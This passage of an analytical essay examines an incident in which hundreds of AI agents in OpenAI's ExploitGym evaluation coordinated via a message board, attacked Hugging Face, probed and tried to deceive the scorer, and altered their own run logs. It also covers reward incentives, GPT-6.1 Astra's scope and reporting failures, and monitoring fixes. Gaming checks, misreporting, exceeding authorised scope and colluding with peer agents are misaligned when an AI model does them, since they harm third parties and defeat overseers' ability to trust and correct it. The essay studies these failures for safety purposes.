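METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers what happened next. METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a Redwood Research researcher to OpenAI for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

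### What the agents were after

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. On that account, their goal was to pass, and they cheated when they couldn't do so legitimately.

Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without using the specified flaw. They didn't just submit it and stop, because they had read the paper on ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check the record of each run to see how the agent had got the flag. As METR understands it, OpenAI hadn't included that check, so the flag alone would have earned full marks.

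The agents therefore put most of their effort into the scorer. They tried to learn how it worked, to swap the programs they were attacking for easier ones, and to alter the records of their own runs. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about the scorer, such as records of other ExploitGym runs.

METR examined 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. About 60% were mainly interested in the scorer, and about 30% in solutions or records. METR didn't have time to check these classifications carefully and says the two motives were often hard to separate. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions, though it also describes attempts to deceive the scorer. METR's emphasis seems better supported, because many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had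 no solution to steal.

"The outcome" could mean at least three things here, and they give an agent different reasons.

| Possible goal | Does an agent with an impossible task have a reason to study the scorer? |
|---|---|
| To retrieve the flag through the specified flaw | No, because fooling the scorer wouldn't achieve this |
| To submit the correct flag | No, because the agent can already do so |
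| To have the scorer pass its run | Yes |

The third goal fits best. It is like the goal of a backup agent that wants its log to look good to a grader, whether or not the agent made a copy or even really tried to.

But some agents gave up their own chance of passing to help others. Several experiments on the scorer required an agent to risk failing its task, and the organisers looked for volunteers. One agent still had a very large budget left when others urged it to end its run early for such an experiment. It agreed, reasoning that its own chance of passing was probably near zero already. By that reasoning it had little to lose, but an agent that wanted only to pass its own run would still have had no reason to volunteer. Another agent decided against part of an experiment because it might help in less than 5% of cases and had perhaps a 20% chance of spoiling the agent's own task, which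 is roughly how an outcome agent would reason about its own run.

METR also found that agents often shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and many wrote about helping their "peers" or the "collective". Perhaps they wanted every agent to pass, or were in the habit of cooperating. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it thinks this behaviour spread to channels the models weren't supposed to use.

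All of these motives are inferences from what the agents did and wrote. METR had about 1,300 records to read, most of them extremely long, so it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found that this model made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The records may also be unreliable, because METR found that agents had altered the output of some commands in about 7% of them, apparently as small tests. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that no such attempt it observed had affected the logs its graders or monitors see.

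### Breaking a rule knowingly

The agents often recognised that they were going beyond their task. METR found no agent that had concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent wrote that its user had authorised only the target server. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

A few agents held back. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another asked on the message board whether it could email a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, and dropped the idea when a third agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating people to get past security). But such concerns rarely changed what agents did. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

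In its search, METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one. Some wrote that reporting wasn't their task, and others wrote that they had no user to tell. They didn't look for a way to report. It would be useful to rerun the evaluation with a simple way to flag an impossible task for a human, since that option sharply reduced cheating by two OpenAI models on ImpossibleBench.

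### How training and oversight contributed

OpenAI traces part of the behaviour to training. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time on a local social media site, but the site gave it no way to set the time. The agent gave itself administrator rights over its environment and used them to change the time. In another task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it got access to the original and copied it. Both agents received a reward.

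Training rewarded the result, so it reinforced whatever had produced that result. When OpenAI reviewed one training run behind the research model, it found that agents probed systems outside their task more often as training went on. This is better evidence of a cause than the attack itself, because it connects the behaviour to rewards the model received. But OpenAI doesn't report training the same model without those rewards, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

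The length of the runs mattered as well. OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to end up on the message board, and that its models rarely gave up on any ExploitGym task. If an agent has a 1% chance each hour of trying something out of bounds, it has about a 10% chance of doing so in ten hours and a 63% chance in a hundred. (The rate is invented, but it illustrates how a model that behaves well in short tests can misbehave in long runs without any change in its goal.)

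According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), people at OpenAI also made mistakes, missing several warning signs or failing to act on them. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were already using the software store as a message board. The staff on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. A week later, the agents' activity crashed the store. OpenAI rebuilt it and restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

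Because the attack had so many causes, we can't infer from it how an agent with an impossible task would have behaved alone, or with OpenAI's usual safeguards. We also can't use it to estimate how often agents overstep. OpenAI found the records it gave METR by searching for signs of the message board or the attack, and the agents in them were a small minority of those it launched. Some of the others may have solved their tasks, reported failure or cheated alone. More generally, we hear about an incident when an agent does something alarming and somebody notices, but nobody publishes a report when an agent meets an obstacle and tells its user. The Decoder reports that METR has asked AI companies to log incidents systematically and to investigate the motives behind the most serious ones. To estimate a rate, researchers would also need to know how often agents met an obstacle and stopped.

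### Giving up too soon and going too far

In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests, it went beyond what it had permission to do without checking with the user. It also fell short in how it reported its work to users.

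The same model had improved on what OpenAI calls "model laziness", which, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, includes giving up when a task becomes hard. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain's view that it is difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. OpenAI was trying to avoid both token effort and success at any cost, and found that the model had improved on the first but got worse on the second. The press reports don't establish that one change caused the other.

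A simple model of rewards suggests why the two might go together. Suppose the backup agent's disk fails. The agent can keep working on the disk, with probability h of making a copy, or take a colleague's disk without permission, with probability p of getting away with it. The reward is 1 for making a copy and 0 for failing or getting caught. Taking the colleague's disk therefore has the higher expected reward whenever p is greater than h. If the agent's own disk is beyond repair, h is 0, so taking the colleague's disk is the better option if there is any chance of getting away with it.

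A developer could give the agent a reward r for reporting that it can't make the copy. With r = 0.3, the agent no longer takes the colleague's disk when p is 0.2, but it also gives up whenever h is below 0.3, even if another hour's work might have saved the disk. A higher r prevents more overreach but also makes the agent give up too early more often.

Instead, the developer could make getting caught worse than failing honestly. If getting caught earns −c and p is the chance of getting away with it, taking the colleague's disk has an expected reward of p − c(1 − p), which is positive only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). With c = 9, the agent needs better than a 90% chance of getting away with it, and it has no new reason to give up early. This works only if the developer catches enough overreach. An agent that is good at hiding what it did has a high p, so GPT-6.1 Astra's inaccurate reports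 are a problem for keeping it within its scope as well as for its honesty.

OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, the model it released in September, stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. But Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra carrying out an unsanctioned attack in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sometimes GPT-6 Astra concluded that an action was out of scope but took it anyway because it seemed harmless or because nobody had explicitly forbidden it. The institute tested it without OpenAI's standard safeguards and noted that it may have realised it was in a simulation. The two findings could both be right, so a general claim that a model stays in scope needs to specify the conditions.

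### What the instructions ask for

The instructions and standards in these cases combine a task with limits, but in different ways.

| Instruction or standard | What the agent has to do | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the speedrun | Post its results | Only to Slack |
| ExploitGym's instructions | Retrieve the flag | Only through the specified flaw |
| System prompt for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Whatever the user asks | Stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions |
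| OpenAI's standard for releasing GPT-6.1 Astra | Work on the task without giving up too easily | Stay within scope and authorisation, and report the work accurately |

The first two ask for a result within limits. That is reasonable when the result is achievable, as it was in the speedrun. When it isn't, an agent can respect the limits only by failing. ExploitGym's warning that any other approach would fail was a weak deterrent for agents with impossible tasks, because they were going to fail anyway. The warning also gave agents a reason to disguise a forbidden approach as the permitted one, and many tried to.

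A *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the user's request. The Codex system prompt adds limits to any task, so the user determines whether the agent has to produce a result or only try. After the attack, OpenAI tested how often models broke into systems outside their task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall to less than a hundredth when the models had the Codex system prompt and the software that normally surrounds them in Codex. OpenAI changed the prompt and the software together, so we can't tell how much the wording contributed. Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when agents can share what they find. A hundredth of the 700 attackers is seven, and a single agent found both the first working credentials for Hugging Face and the first way to extract data from its servers.

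OpenAI also recommends a setting in Codex that covers cases the wording doesn't. Before the agent takes an action that needs special permission, a second model reviews it and either blocks it or asks the user. OpenAI tested this reviewer on runs from the attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. Asking the user also gives an agent that has run out of authorised options a way to continue without breaking a rule.

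The release standard comes closest to requiring an attempt within limits, much as the duty to prevent genocide does. An agent can meet it on an impossible task by trying what it is allowed to try and then accurately reporting that it failed. To apply the standard, OpenAI has to decide how much an agent must try before it may stop. For the backup agent, enough effort might mean trying the spare disk in the drawer, asking the administrator whether it may use her colleague's, and telling her before midnight if there is still no copy.
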